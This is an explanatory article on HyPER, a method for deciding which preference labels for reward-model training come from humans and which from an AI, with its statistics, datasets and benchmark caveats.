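# HyPER: Routing Preference Labels Between Human and AI Annotators

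## Human labels, AI labels and the reasons for mixing them

HyPER, short for Hybrid Preference Router, is a method for deciding which of the judgments used to train a language model should come from people and which from another language model. Lester James V. Miranda of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and eight co-authors posted it in October 2024 and published it in July 2025 at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Hybrid Preferences* that human judgments are expensive, slow to collect and very uneven in quality, while a language model's judgments are cheap and plentiful but have their own biases and errors. HyPER divides a pool of comparisons between the two sources to try to get the best performance from a model trained on the result.

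### From a label to a trained model

HyPER sorts preference instances, each of which consists of a prompt, two model answers, and a label that marks the better answer or a tie. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, Ai2's announcement of the method, compares the task to choosing between two advertisements for a sourdough business. A human label is a person's judgment on an instance, and an AI label is a language model's. Both kinds of label only compare the two answers. Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but the label is still useful if it picks the less wrong one.

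Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted probability that a judge prefers A is σ(2 − 1), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which is −log of the probability predicted for the actual label. If the label is A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the label is B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, about 2.7 times as strongly. The formula has no term for who made the label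 or whether it was correct, so a mistaken label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than a correct label that confirms them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human labels and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the same procedure with AI labels. In both, the last step amplifies whatever the reward model has learned from its labels, including the mistakes.

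### The case for AI labels

The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used roughly ten principles written in plain language. The researchers showed a model a harmful prompt, two answers and one of the principles, and asked it as a multiple-choice question which answer was better. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, so the reward model was already trained on both human and AI labels, with the topic deciding in advance which kind was used. Bai and colleagues noted that they could have mixed both kinds for helpfulness and for harmlessness, but they wanted to test how far they could reduce human input.

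Some of their reasons had little to do with cost. Ten principles let anyone see what the assistant is being trained to do, which nobody could work out by reading tens of thousands of human labels. They could also change the objective without a new round of data collection. They expected AI systems to reach human level on more and more tasks, and wanted methods of supervision that could keep up. Human labels had also caused a problem in earlier work, where crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts and the assistant trained on those labels could get stuck being evasive for the rest of a conversation.

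In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google directly compared the two kinds of label, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Lee's team trained one small model with human labels and another with labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then asked human evaluators to judge the outputs. The baseline was a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

| Task | What evaluators measured | AI labels | Human labels |
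|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | Answers rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences on the first two tasks are not statistically significant, and evaluators liked the two models equally well in direct comparison. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, which probably raised their win rates. After a correction for length, their win rates on summarization fell to 59% and 61%, but the two models remained on par.

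Lee and colleagues also found that PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on summarization 78.0% of the time. An earlier estimate put agreement between human annotators on that dataset at 73–77%. However, Lee and colleagues had kept only the examples on which the human annotator was highly confident, which makes the model's 78.0% less impressive.

AI labels are clearly cheaper than human labels. Lee and colleagues put an AI label at 6 cents and a human label at 67 cents, using 2023 rates. By 2026 the gap had grown, with Lambert putting a human label at $1 to more than $10 and an AI label at less than one cent. Human labels also take longer to collect. In the typical vendor contract Lambert describes, data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer throws away much of the early batches, which serve largely for calibration. A team using a language model can relabel its whole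 dataset as soon as it changes the instructions.

### The case for human labels

The main argument against AI labels is that a model makes systematic mistakes, and a system trained on its labels learns them. Lee and colleagues raised this concern about their own method, warning that AI labels could transfer a model's biases to the system being trained, which might then amplify them. They held that in medicine, law and employment, human experts who follow strict labelling policies should be the gold standard.

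Lee and colleagues found position bias in their own data. When they swapped the order of the two summaries and asked again, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and in 94% of those it was the first position. The smallest PaLM 2 model did this in 56% of cases, nearly always favouring the second position. Lee and colleagues dealt with the problem by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results. There is no equally simple way to correct for a model judge's preference for confident prose, or for its preference for its own answers, which Lambert lists as a known fault.

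As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". Noise here means random errors, and bias means errors that consistently go in the same direction. The distinction matters when scores are fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula. If A is the better answer in many similar instances, and the labels are wrong at random a quarter of the time, the loss is lowest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals the share of labels for A, which is 0.75, so the score difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. The noise narrows the gap between the answers, but A still scores higher, and more labels make the estimate steadier.

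Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce very different reward models. A labeller who always picks the longer answer might also be right on 75% of instances. That labeller is wrong on exactly the quarter of instances where the shorter answer is better. A reward model can easily detect length, so it learns to rank the worse answer first on those instances, and more labels from the same source reinforce the error.

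The rule's description of human labels as "low-bias" needs some qualification. Lambert's own chapter on preference data describes human labels that favour flattery, long answers and certain formatting, and the evasiveness Bai and colleagues encountered was a bias of crowdworkers. The term is best read as meaning that people are less biased than models, or that their biases are different.

Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and says larger operations will probably add human data later. He cites HyPER and a related method, RLTHF, as recent research in which the best results on benchmarks that include some reasoning tasks came from sending a set of difficult instances to people and most of the rest to a model. Lambert reports that companies widely regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies keep finding that AI labels do about as well.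 He adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what balance they use. The companies' belief is weak evidence about label quality, since a company might value human data for the control it gives over a product's style. Lambert says researchers have not studied that possibility.

### Independent errors and repeated ones

Repetition is the usual cure for noise. If three people are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

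0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

A majority vote of five such people would be right in about 90% of cases. Voting doesn't help the model that always picks the longer answer, because it gives the same answer all three times it is asked. Its majority is still right in 75% of cases.

Real models can produce a different chain of reasoning each time developers sample them, but averaging over the samples helps little or not at all. Bai and colleagues got a slight improvement by averaging over five samples. When Lee and colleagues averaged over sixteen, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. They suspected that the random sampling produced poorer reasoning.

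Using a panel of different models helps, but by much less than the number of models would suggest. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula treats k votes with average correlation ρ as equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole set.

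That experiment used a classification task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers preference pairs, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Mixing model families and prompt styles did not remove the shared errors, but variety helped somewhat. Error correlations averaged 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed.

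Human annotators' errors can also be correlated, and the 84% above holds only if they are independent. Annotators work from the same instructions, and a fluent wrong answer may fool all of them. Uneven difficulty can also make errors correlated, even when nothing misleads the annotators. Suppose half the instances are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other half so hard that everyone guesses between two labels. Each person is right 75% of the time, and so is a majority of three, because a majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people rated whether statements were factual, a majority vote raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, less than three independent raters would achieve. Extra human labels therefore help most on instances where people know something but make random mistakes, and help little where people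 don't know enough to judge.

### What routing requires

None of this shows that a mixture should beat the better of the two sources. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human-labelled and AI-labelled data together, without trying to choose between the labels, and found no improvement. The resulting model beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

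Choosing between human and AI labels for each instance can help only under certain conditions. In a hypothetical dataset, people label 75% of instances correctly in each half, while a model labels 90% correctly in the first half and 60% in the second. Either source alone is 75% accurate overall, but using the model for the first half and people for the second raises accuracy to 82.5%. The gain disappears if people and the model are weak on the same instances, or if nobody can tell beforehand which half an instance belongs to.

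There is some evidence that both conditions can hold. In the factuality experiment of *Human-AI Complementarity*, the AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human majority. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people handled the cases on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. People were significantly more accurate than the AI on those cases, so its low confidence was a usable warning of error. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of tests and reports less encouraging results. On most tests, the human was right and the AI wrong far less often than the reverse, so a router has to pick out a relatively small set of cases. On some tests, however, the errors clustered by type of task, and the number of reasoning steps a question required looked like a workable signal for routing.

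Those experiments had correct answers to check against, which preference instances generally lack. HyPER still relies on the same premise, that human annotators and language models, in Miranda's words, "tend to excel and struggle in different scenarios". It also assumes that measurable features of an instance reveal which scenario it belongs to. Without correct answers, HyPER judges labels by the performance of the reward model trained on them. It estimates that performance with a regression fitted to instances that have both kinds of label.

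## How HyPER decides which labels come from people

Ai2 built a dataset called MultiPref to provide instances with both human and AI labels. A hybrid mix is a preference dataset where some instances carry human labels and the rest carry AI labels. HyPER's regression, the performance prediction model (PPM), estimates how well a reward model trained on a given mix would do on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. HyPER compares the estimates for many possible mixes and keeps the mix with the highest estimate.

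### The MultiPref dataset

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports that MultiPref has 10,461 preference instances. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,323 different prompts, or about two pairs of answers per prompt. The prompts come from public collections of chatbot conversations, including ShareGPT and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Tülu 2 as the models that wrote the answers.

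Two crowdworkers and two people with a relevant graduate degree judged each instance. They picked the better answer overall or declared a tie, and marked whether their preference was clear or slight. They also compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. GPT-4 supplied the AI labels, including labels for some of its own answers. This may have biased them, since Lambert describes model judges as preferring their own writing.

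Papers that use MultiPref report different numbers of annotators. Kaufmann's and Ferrara's teams both report 227, while *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 189, with an average of 225 judgments each. That makes about 42,500 judgments, close to the 41,844 expected from four judgments on each of 10,461 instances, so the papers seem to differ only on the number of people.

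The annotators often disagreed. About 26% of the judgments were ties, and Ferrara and colleagues removed these, leaving 30,847. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite answers on about 39% of instances, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. They measured a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a sample of disagreements that the researchers sorted by hand, answer length played a part in 38% and errors in the answers in only 14%.

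A single human label per instance hides any disagreement among the four annotators. Ai2 did not explain in its announcement of HyPER how the team combined four judgments into one label, and the method can make a difference. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model to score two answers further apart the more the four annotators agreed, and it scored 3.0 percentage points higher on the RewardBench 2 benchmark than a model with standard training.

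### Building a training set for the PPM

HyPER first tags every instance with features. Miranda gives prompt length and the similarity of the two answers as examples, and also analyses how much safety concern a prompt raises and how many constraints, goals or requirements it contains. None of these depends on the label, so a team can tag an instance before anyone has judged it. A property such as length has to be divided into ranges so that the instances in each range can be counted. One feature might be "prompt of 100 to 200 words", and an instance will normally have several features.

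HyPER next builds hybrid mixes, which all contain the same prompts and answers but use either the human label or the GPT-4 label for each instance. With 10,461 instances, there are 2^10,461 possible mixes. Nobody could train a reward model on more than a tiny sample of them, so HyPER needs a regression.

For each mix in the sample, the team trains a reward model and measures its score on RewardBench. The mix then becomes one row in the PPM's training data. The row holds the score and a set of counts:

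x_j = the number of human-routed instances that have feature j

An instance is "human-routed" if the mix uses its human label. A hypothetical row might have 1,200 human-routed instances with long prompts, 800 with similar answers, and a score of 72.4. The row does not record which instances those were or what any of the labels were. Its counts also include instances that the person and GPT-4 labeled the same way, for which the choice of annotator does not change the reward model's training data. On a new dataset, nobody can know in advance where the two labels will match.

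The PPM is a quadratic regression from the counts to the score. The general form of such a regression, given here as an illustration and not as the equation in the HyPER paper, is:

score ≈ b₀ + Σ_j b_j x_j + Σ_j c_j x_j² + Σ_{j<k} d_jk x_j x_k

The constant b₀ is the predicted score when every label comes from the AI, since all the counts are then zero. Each b_j gives the effect of the first few human labels on instances with feature j, and c_j lets that effect grow or shrink as the count rises. The last sum covers pairs of features. For example, if d_jk were negative for long prompts and similar answers, human labels on long prompts would add less to the predicted score when the mix already has many human labels on similar answers. Fitting the regression means choosing the coefficients that bring the predicted scores closest to the measured ones.

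The full form has 66 coefficients with 10 features and 231 with 20. Each row of training data requires training one reward model, and a regression with more coefficients than rows can fit its training data perfectly but predict new mixes badly. Dropping the pair terms would cut the totals to 21 and 41, but the PPM could not represent interactions between features.

Developers use the same approach to choose pretraining data, the text on which a language model is first trained. *RegMix* (2024) trains very small models on various mixtures of text, fits a regression to the results and uses it to pick a mixture for a much larger model. *Olmix* (2026) compares several types of regression and finds that the best one depends on the number of training runs. BiMix did best with 25 runs, while a log-linear model was consistently ahead from 75 runs up. The search relies entirely on the regression's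 predictions, so a poor fit leads to a poor mix. The same is true of HyPER, which uses a quadratic, and a different curve might suit preference data better.

### An example with one feature

Suppose that 400 instances in a dataset have some feature, that all other labels stay fixed, and that fitting the PPM has produced this equation:

score = 70 + 0.04x − 0.0001x²

All the numbers are invented. Here x is the number of those 400 instances that go to people. The last column of the table shows how much the predicted score changes if one more instance goes to a person.

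| Human-routed instances (x) | Predicted score | Effect of one more human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | +0.04 |
| 100 | 73 | +0.02 |
| 200 | 74 | about 0 |
| 300 | 73 | −0.02 |
| 400 | 70 | −0.04 |

HyPER would send 200 of the instances to people. Using only human labels gives the same predicted score as using only AI labels, and the best mix raises that score by four points. The first 100 human labels add three points and the next 100 add one.

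The 101st human label raises the score but the 301st lowers it, even though the PPM does not distinguish between the instances involved. Label accuracy alone can't explain this. If the human-routed instances are chosen at random from the 400, each additional one changes the expected number of correct labels by the same amount, so a graph of expected accuracy against x is a straight line. Any curve must come from how the labels affect the reward model.

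One possible explanation is how reward models learn from conflicting labels. Suppose that on 100 nearly identical instances, the AI always picks the wrong answer and people are right 75% of the time. With 60 human labels, about 45 of the 100 labels are correct, and a reward model that fits them will rank the wrong answer first. With 80 human labels, about 60 are correct, and the model will rank the right answer first. RewardBench only checks which answer gets the higher score, so nearly all of the improvement comes around the 67th human label, when correct labels become the majority. Further human labels help little, and they can do harm if the same feature also covers instances that the AI labels correctly, where they mostly add noise. A real dataset has many such groups with different thresholds, and a smooth curve roughly summarizes them.

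### Choosing a mix

Once the PPM is fitted, testing another mix takes almost no computation. HyPER simulates candidate mixes, counts the human-routed instances with each feature, and puts the counts into the regression. It keeps the candidate with the highest predicted score. For comparison, *RegMix* used its regression to predict the results of 1,000,000 text mixtures in less than 10 seconds of processor time.

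Every prediction has some error, so the candidate with the highest predicted score in a long list is likely to be one whose score the regression has overestimated. *RegMix* reduced this risk by averaging its top 100 mixtures, but HyPER, as Miranda describes it, takes the single candidate with the highest prediction. Measuring the actual score of a selected mix therefore requires training a reward model on it.

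HyPER does not consider the cost of labels when choosing which ones come from people. Miranda and colleagues define the problem as finding the combination of labels that maximizes predicted performance on a given metric, so HyPER saves money only where the PPM predicts that more human labels would not help. A team with a fixed budget could still use the PPM by limiting the candidates to mixes it can afford. In the invented example, a team that could pay for only 100 human labels would get a predicted score of 73.

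Training the PPM requires both a human label and an AI label for every instance, because each mix in the sample needs a different selection from the two sets. For MultiPref, this meant more than 40,000 human judgments. At $1 each, the bottom of Lambert's range, they would cost about $42,000, not including the cost of training the reward models. Applying the PPM to a new dataset is much cheaper. A team tags the unlabelled instances, uses HyPER to choose a mix, and then collects one label for each instance from the source the mix specifies. The initial expense makes sense if the same PPM works for many datasets.

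Whether the PPM works on other datasets depends partly on their size. The PPM uses counts, so a larger dataset can produce values of x far outside the range on which Ai2 fitted the regression, where quadratic curves quickly become inaccurate. At x = 1,000, the invented equation predicts a benchmark score of 10, which is absurd because guessing between two answers would score about 50. A team could avoid the worst errors by splitting a large dataset into parts about the size of MultiPref, or by fitting the regression to proportions.

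The PPM's coefficients also depend on who did the labelling. They describe the trade-off between MultiPref's annotators and GPT-4, a 2023 model. If a team uses a much stronger model for its AI labels, some instances the PPM sends to people may no longer need them. Updating the PPM would mean relabelling MultiPref with the new model, which is cheap, and training new reward models, but the human labels could be reused.

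### Predicting for whole datasets

The PPM makes its prediction for a whole dataset, and HyPER never estimates whether a particular label is right. The value of a human label depends on which other instances have human labels. In the example, a human label for the same instance adds 0.02 points if 100 similar instances already have human labels and subtracts 0.02 if 300 do. Most routing methods work on individual items. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, routes each input according to how uncertain its label is, and *RLTHF* (2025) starts with AI labels and uses a reward model's scores to select some for human annotation.

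The PPM takes only counts as input, so instances with identical features are interchangeable. If two prompts match on every feature, such as length and level of safety concern, swapping their labellers leaves every x_j and the predicted score unchanged. HyPER can determine that 200 instances of some type should go to people, but it has no basis for choosing which 200. If GPT-4 makes most of its mistakes on a few instances within that type, HyPER will send those to people only by luck, unless someone adds a feature that distinguishes them.

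Because HyPER works with whole datasets, it doesn't have to assume that either kind of label is the true one. Other methods do, such as *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which treats each human label as a possibly corrupted copy of a hidden, error-free preference and estimates how often each annotator is right. That is a reasonable model of misclicks and carelessness, but it fits MultiPref less well, because Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreement there to differences in taste and ambiguous prompts. If one person wants a short answer and another wants a long one, there may be no error to correct.

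*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes human labels as correct and tries to decide whose to collect. In its calculations, a human label removes all the error on an instance, so collecting another can never do harm. This suits its goal of representing each individual's preferences accurately, since people are the authorities on what they themselves prefer. HyPER, which has a different goal, treats a human label as one of two imperfect options, and its fitted curve can turn downward as human labels are added.

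HyPER still needs a standard of correctness and uses RewardBench, where one answer in each pair counts as better. A standard from outside the labels helps because, as Ferrara and colleagues proved, labels alone can show how annotators' biases differ but not how large a bias they all share. If every annotator favours long answers to the same degree, the labels look the same as they would if long answers were better. An outside benchmark can distinguish the two cases if it doesn't have the same bias. HyPER will select more labels from whichever source leads to better agreement with RewardBench, whether or not RewardBench measures what a developer wants from the final language model.

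## What the hybrid mixes gained

Miranda and colleagues report that the mixes HyPER chose improved reward model performance on RewardBench by 7–13% over using only human or only AI labels. The advantage also held for preference datasets that weren't used to fit the PPM, and for other base models, the language models from which developers build reward models. The hybrid mix also did 2–3% better in Best-of-N tests, in which a language model generates N answers to a prompt and the answer with the highest reward model score becomes the output.

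Miranda and colleagues do not specify in their abstract whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains. If a reward model trained only on human labels scored 70 on RewardBench, a gain of 7–13 points would bring the score to 77–83, while a relative gain of 7–13% would bring it to about 75–79. Either would be a large improvement for a change that leaves the prompts and answers the same.

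Both comparisons are with all-human or all-AI labels, so these figures alone don't show how much of the gain comes from routing and how much from mixing. The natural control is a random mix with the same share of human labels. Mixing alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, since Lee and colleagues got no improvement from combining human and AI data without routing, though they worked on summarization rather than general prompts.

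### How many human labels the mixes needed

In Ai2's announcement, Miranda reports that a mix with about 37% human labels (roughly 3,900 of the 10,461 instances) outperformed the fully human-labelled version of MultiPref. Replacing the human labels with GPT-4's on the other 6,600 improved the reward model's performance on RewardBench, or at least did not reduce it. Miranda describes similar patterns on three existing preference datasets, HelpSteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm.

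Ai2 got these results by simulation, using datasets that already had human labels. This is a fair test of whether a mix can beat all-human labels, but a weaker test of a real annotation project, where people would see only the instances HyPER sent them. Annotators who get mostly demanding prompts might work more slowly or make more mistakes than they did on a full dataset.

Miranda gives no prices, so the 37% measures human labels, not money. At the prices Lambert quotes, human labels account for nearly all of a dataset's cost, so having people provide only 37% of the labels would save close to 63% if every human label cost the same. But if the instances sent to people take twice as long as average to label, they would require 74% of the labour needed to label the whole dataset by hand, and the saving would shrink to about 26%.

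Fitting the PPM also requires human labels, which would cost about $42,000 for MultiPref at $1 per judgment. Labeling a new dataset of the same size, with one human judgment per instance, would cost about $10,500 entirely by hand and about $4,000 with a 37% mix. A team that paid for its own PPM would therefore need about seven such datasets to recover the cost of the labels. Ai2 has released its code and MultiPref, so other teams can avoid most of that expense if Ai2's PPM suits their data.

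Ding and colleagues also simulated buying labels, using existing datasets of synthetic personas and revealing each label only after their method had chosen it. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, they closed 75–86% of the gap between language models trained entirely on AI labels and models trained entirely on correct ones. Their method treats human labels as correct, so it could never beat the all-human result. HyPER's mixes did beat training on human labels alone, which is possible only because Ai2 measured success against something other than those labels.

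### What RewardBench measures

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with one answer marked better and one marked worse. Five of HyPER's nine authors, including Miranda, had worked on the benchmark.

| Section | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | The more thorough and correct answer to an open-ended request |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer that follows the instructions over one that is subtly off |
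| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a dangerous request, but an answer to a harmless one that only sounds dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics over a version with a mistake |

The four sections count equally toward the overall score, despite their different sizes. Older test sets of human preferences form a fifth section with half the weight of the others. A reward model could therefore gain 7 points overall by improving about 30 points in only one of the four. In 2024, some sections left much more room for improvement than others. Among the top 20 open models that Lambert and colleagues listed, scores on Chat were mostly above 90%, while scores on Chat Hard ranged from 47% to 77%.

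Lambert and colleagues chose many pairs in which one answer is better for a reason people can verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. These pairs do not test differences in taste, which caused much of the disagreement among MultiPref's annotators. A higher score is therefore good evidence that a mix trained the reward model to recognize mistakes and unsuitable refusals, but much weaker evidence that the model can predict which of two sound answers people would find more pleasant to read.

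Chat Hard may also favour human labels. It includes pairs designed to fool language models acting as judges, and a reward model trained only on GPT-4's labels could inherit the weaknesses these pairs exploit. Human labels would then help more on RewardBench than on ordinary requests.

### One benchmark as target and test

The PPM learns to predict RewardBench scores, and RewardBench is also the main test of the mixes that HyPER selects. Miranda and colleagues do not say, in the abstract or in Ai2's announcement, whether they held out part of the benchmark for the final test. If they did not, some of the gain could come from choosing mixes that happen to suit the benchmark's prompts. Trying the method on unseen preference datasets does not remove the problem, because the resulting mixes were still evaluated on RewardBench.

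The Best-of-N results are the best answer to this objection, because they come from benchmarks that the PPM was not trained to predict. The hybrid mixes gained on those benchmarks too, though by less. The method also does not require RewardBench, so a team that distrusts that metric can substitute another.

Luck with individual prompts could account for only a small part of the gain. For a reward model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the overall score is a little under one point, and even the luckiest of many equally good mixes would probably gain only two or three points. A more serious concern is that HyPER may favour labels that teach the skills RewardBench covers, at the expense of skills the benchmark leaves out. Different benchmarks might reveal this, but more prompts of the same kind would not.

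### RewardBench and its successors

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and a set of newer benchmarks. The scores were positively correlated overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same. The table shows four of the models with detailed scores in that paper. The last column is an average over six newer benchmarks.

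| Reward model | RewardBench | Newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 63.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 67.0 |

The first model has the lowest RewardBench score but the highest average elsewhere, even though it is by far the smallest. Liu's team trained it on 26 million preference pairs. Among the other three models, those with higher RewardBench scores also have higher averages elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so there are fewer independent attempts at the top of the ranking than there appear to be.

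This is a reason to be cautious about HyPER's gain, especially any part of it above a score of 80. But models from different developers differ in size, base model and training data, whereas HyPER's mixes differ only in their labels. A more controlled comparison is available for RewardBench 2, which Ai2 researchers and collaborators released eight months after HyPER was first posted.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the old prompts, many of which came from benchmarks that developers also use to test finished language models. About 70% of the 1,865 new prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. It adds sections on factual accuracy, on following precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter, and on questions with several equally good answers. In most sections the reward model must pick one right answer out of four, which lowers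 the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a reward model to rank the right answer above three wrong ones. If a model ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks it above all three about 73% of the time (0.9³).

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, data and training settings. Among the 17 they later used in reinforcement learning, scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was lower for models from other developers, which Malik's team took as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench. HyPER's reward models also come from a controlled set-up, but HyPER selects mixes for their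 predicted scores on the original RewardBench. The 0.97 correlation is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't settle how much of HyPER's gain would carry over to RewardBench 2.

### From choosing answers to training a model

A reward model can improve a lot at comparing answers while Best-of-N results improve only a little. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers are all right on 40% of prompts, all wrong on 30%, and mixed on the remaining 30%. The reward model's choice matters only on the mixed prompts. If it picks a right answer on 60% of those, overall accuracy is 40 + 18 = 58%. Raising the 60% to 70% brings overall accuracy to 61%, so a ten-point improvement on the mixed prompts adds three points overall.

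The gain was 7–13% on RewardBench but 2–3% with Best-of-N. A drop of about this size might be expected even if the RewardBench gain were entirely real, but it would also fit a gain that was partly specific to RewardBench. The two figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores are a good guide to Best-of-N performance. Across 113 reward models and seven sets of tasks, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of choosing the best of 16 answers. But when they used 17 selected reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Results were much worse if the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even when the reward model had a high score. Other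 reward model benchmarks showed the same pattern.

HyPER's published tests cover reward modelling and Best-of-N, and Ding and colleagues note that it remains open whether the gains transfer to training a language model. Malik's results suggest that they might not. If a difference of nearly 19 points between reward models has little effect on PPO, a better mix of labels could raise the benchmark score without changing the trained language model much.

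Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) reported an even less favourable result in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each of nine reward models, most of them high scorers on RewardBench, to choose training pairs for the same language model, then collected 12,190 blind votes from people who compared the trained models' answers. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that people liked less, and four of the nine trained models did no better than the original. Nine reward models is a small sample, and because most were strong, it left out the weak ones that RewardBench can most easily identify. They also used DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, so the results might differ with PPO.

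More recent work also finds only a loose connection between accuracy and training results. In *R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write out a judgment before choosing, accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the language models trained with them. On one benchmark, all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and a strong correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a reason for the loose connection. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some wrong rankings do no harm during reinforcement learning and a few help. Measures that account for this usually predicted training results better, though the correlation could still be weak.

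### Changing the target

Optimizing HyPER for a different metric requires no new labels. A team would evaluate the reward models in the PPM's training set on the new metric and refit the regression to those scores. RewardBench 2 would be an easy substitute. Best-of-N would take more computation, since a language model has to generate many answers and each reward model has to score them all.

The most direct target would be the performance of a trained language model, but that would require a full training run for every row of the PPM's data. Frick and colleagues call a single evaluation of this kind prohibitively expensive. They also tested a measure that takes less compute and may be useful here. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted people's votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Their explanation is that a language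 model in training can exploit a weakness in any category. A team could therefore fit the PPM to the lowest section score instead of the average. That would probably change which instances HyPER sends to people, because a human label that helps only in a strong section would no longer raise the predicted score.

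## Which prompts are worth a person's judgment

HyPER also reports that prompts in MultiPref with moderate safety concern or moderate complexity tend to gain the most from human labels. Safety concern is how much discomfort the user's instruction causes, and complexity depends on how many requirements the instruction sets.

Miranda's tentative explanation is that simple prompts may not need a person, and complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for a model. The invented numbers below show how this could produce a peak at moderate complexity.

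| Prompt | AI label right | Human label right | Gain from a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
| Moderately complex | 75% | 85% | 10 points |
| Very complex | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

People are most accurate on the simple prompts, but a human label adds nothing there because the AI is just as accurate.

The explanation fits complexity better than safety. A request for help building a bomb raises serious safety concerns, but it is easy to judge because almost everyone thinks the assistant should refuse. Human labels may add little there because AI annotators already judge those prompts correctly. When the concern is moderate, a refusal could be sensible or overcautious. RewardBench's Safety section tests that distinction and makes up more than a fifth of the overall score, so the trend may partly reflect the benchmark HyPER optimizes for.

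### Difficulty, uncertainty and disagreement

A prompt is hard if labellers often get it wrong, uncertain if the AI has little confidence in its label, and disputed if people prefer different answers. It benefits from a human label if replacing the AI's label improves the reward model. These properties can overlap, but a prompt can be hard, uncertain or disputed without benefiting from a human label. The very complex prompts in the table are the hardest, yet they gain nothing from human labels. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI annotators: a router should allocate extra reasoning based on how much it is likely to improve the label, not on how hard the example is.

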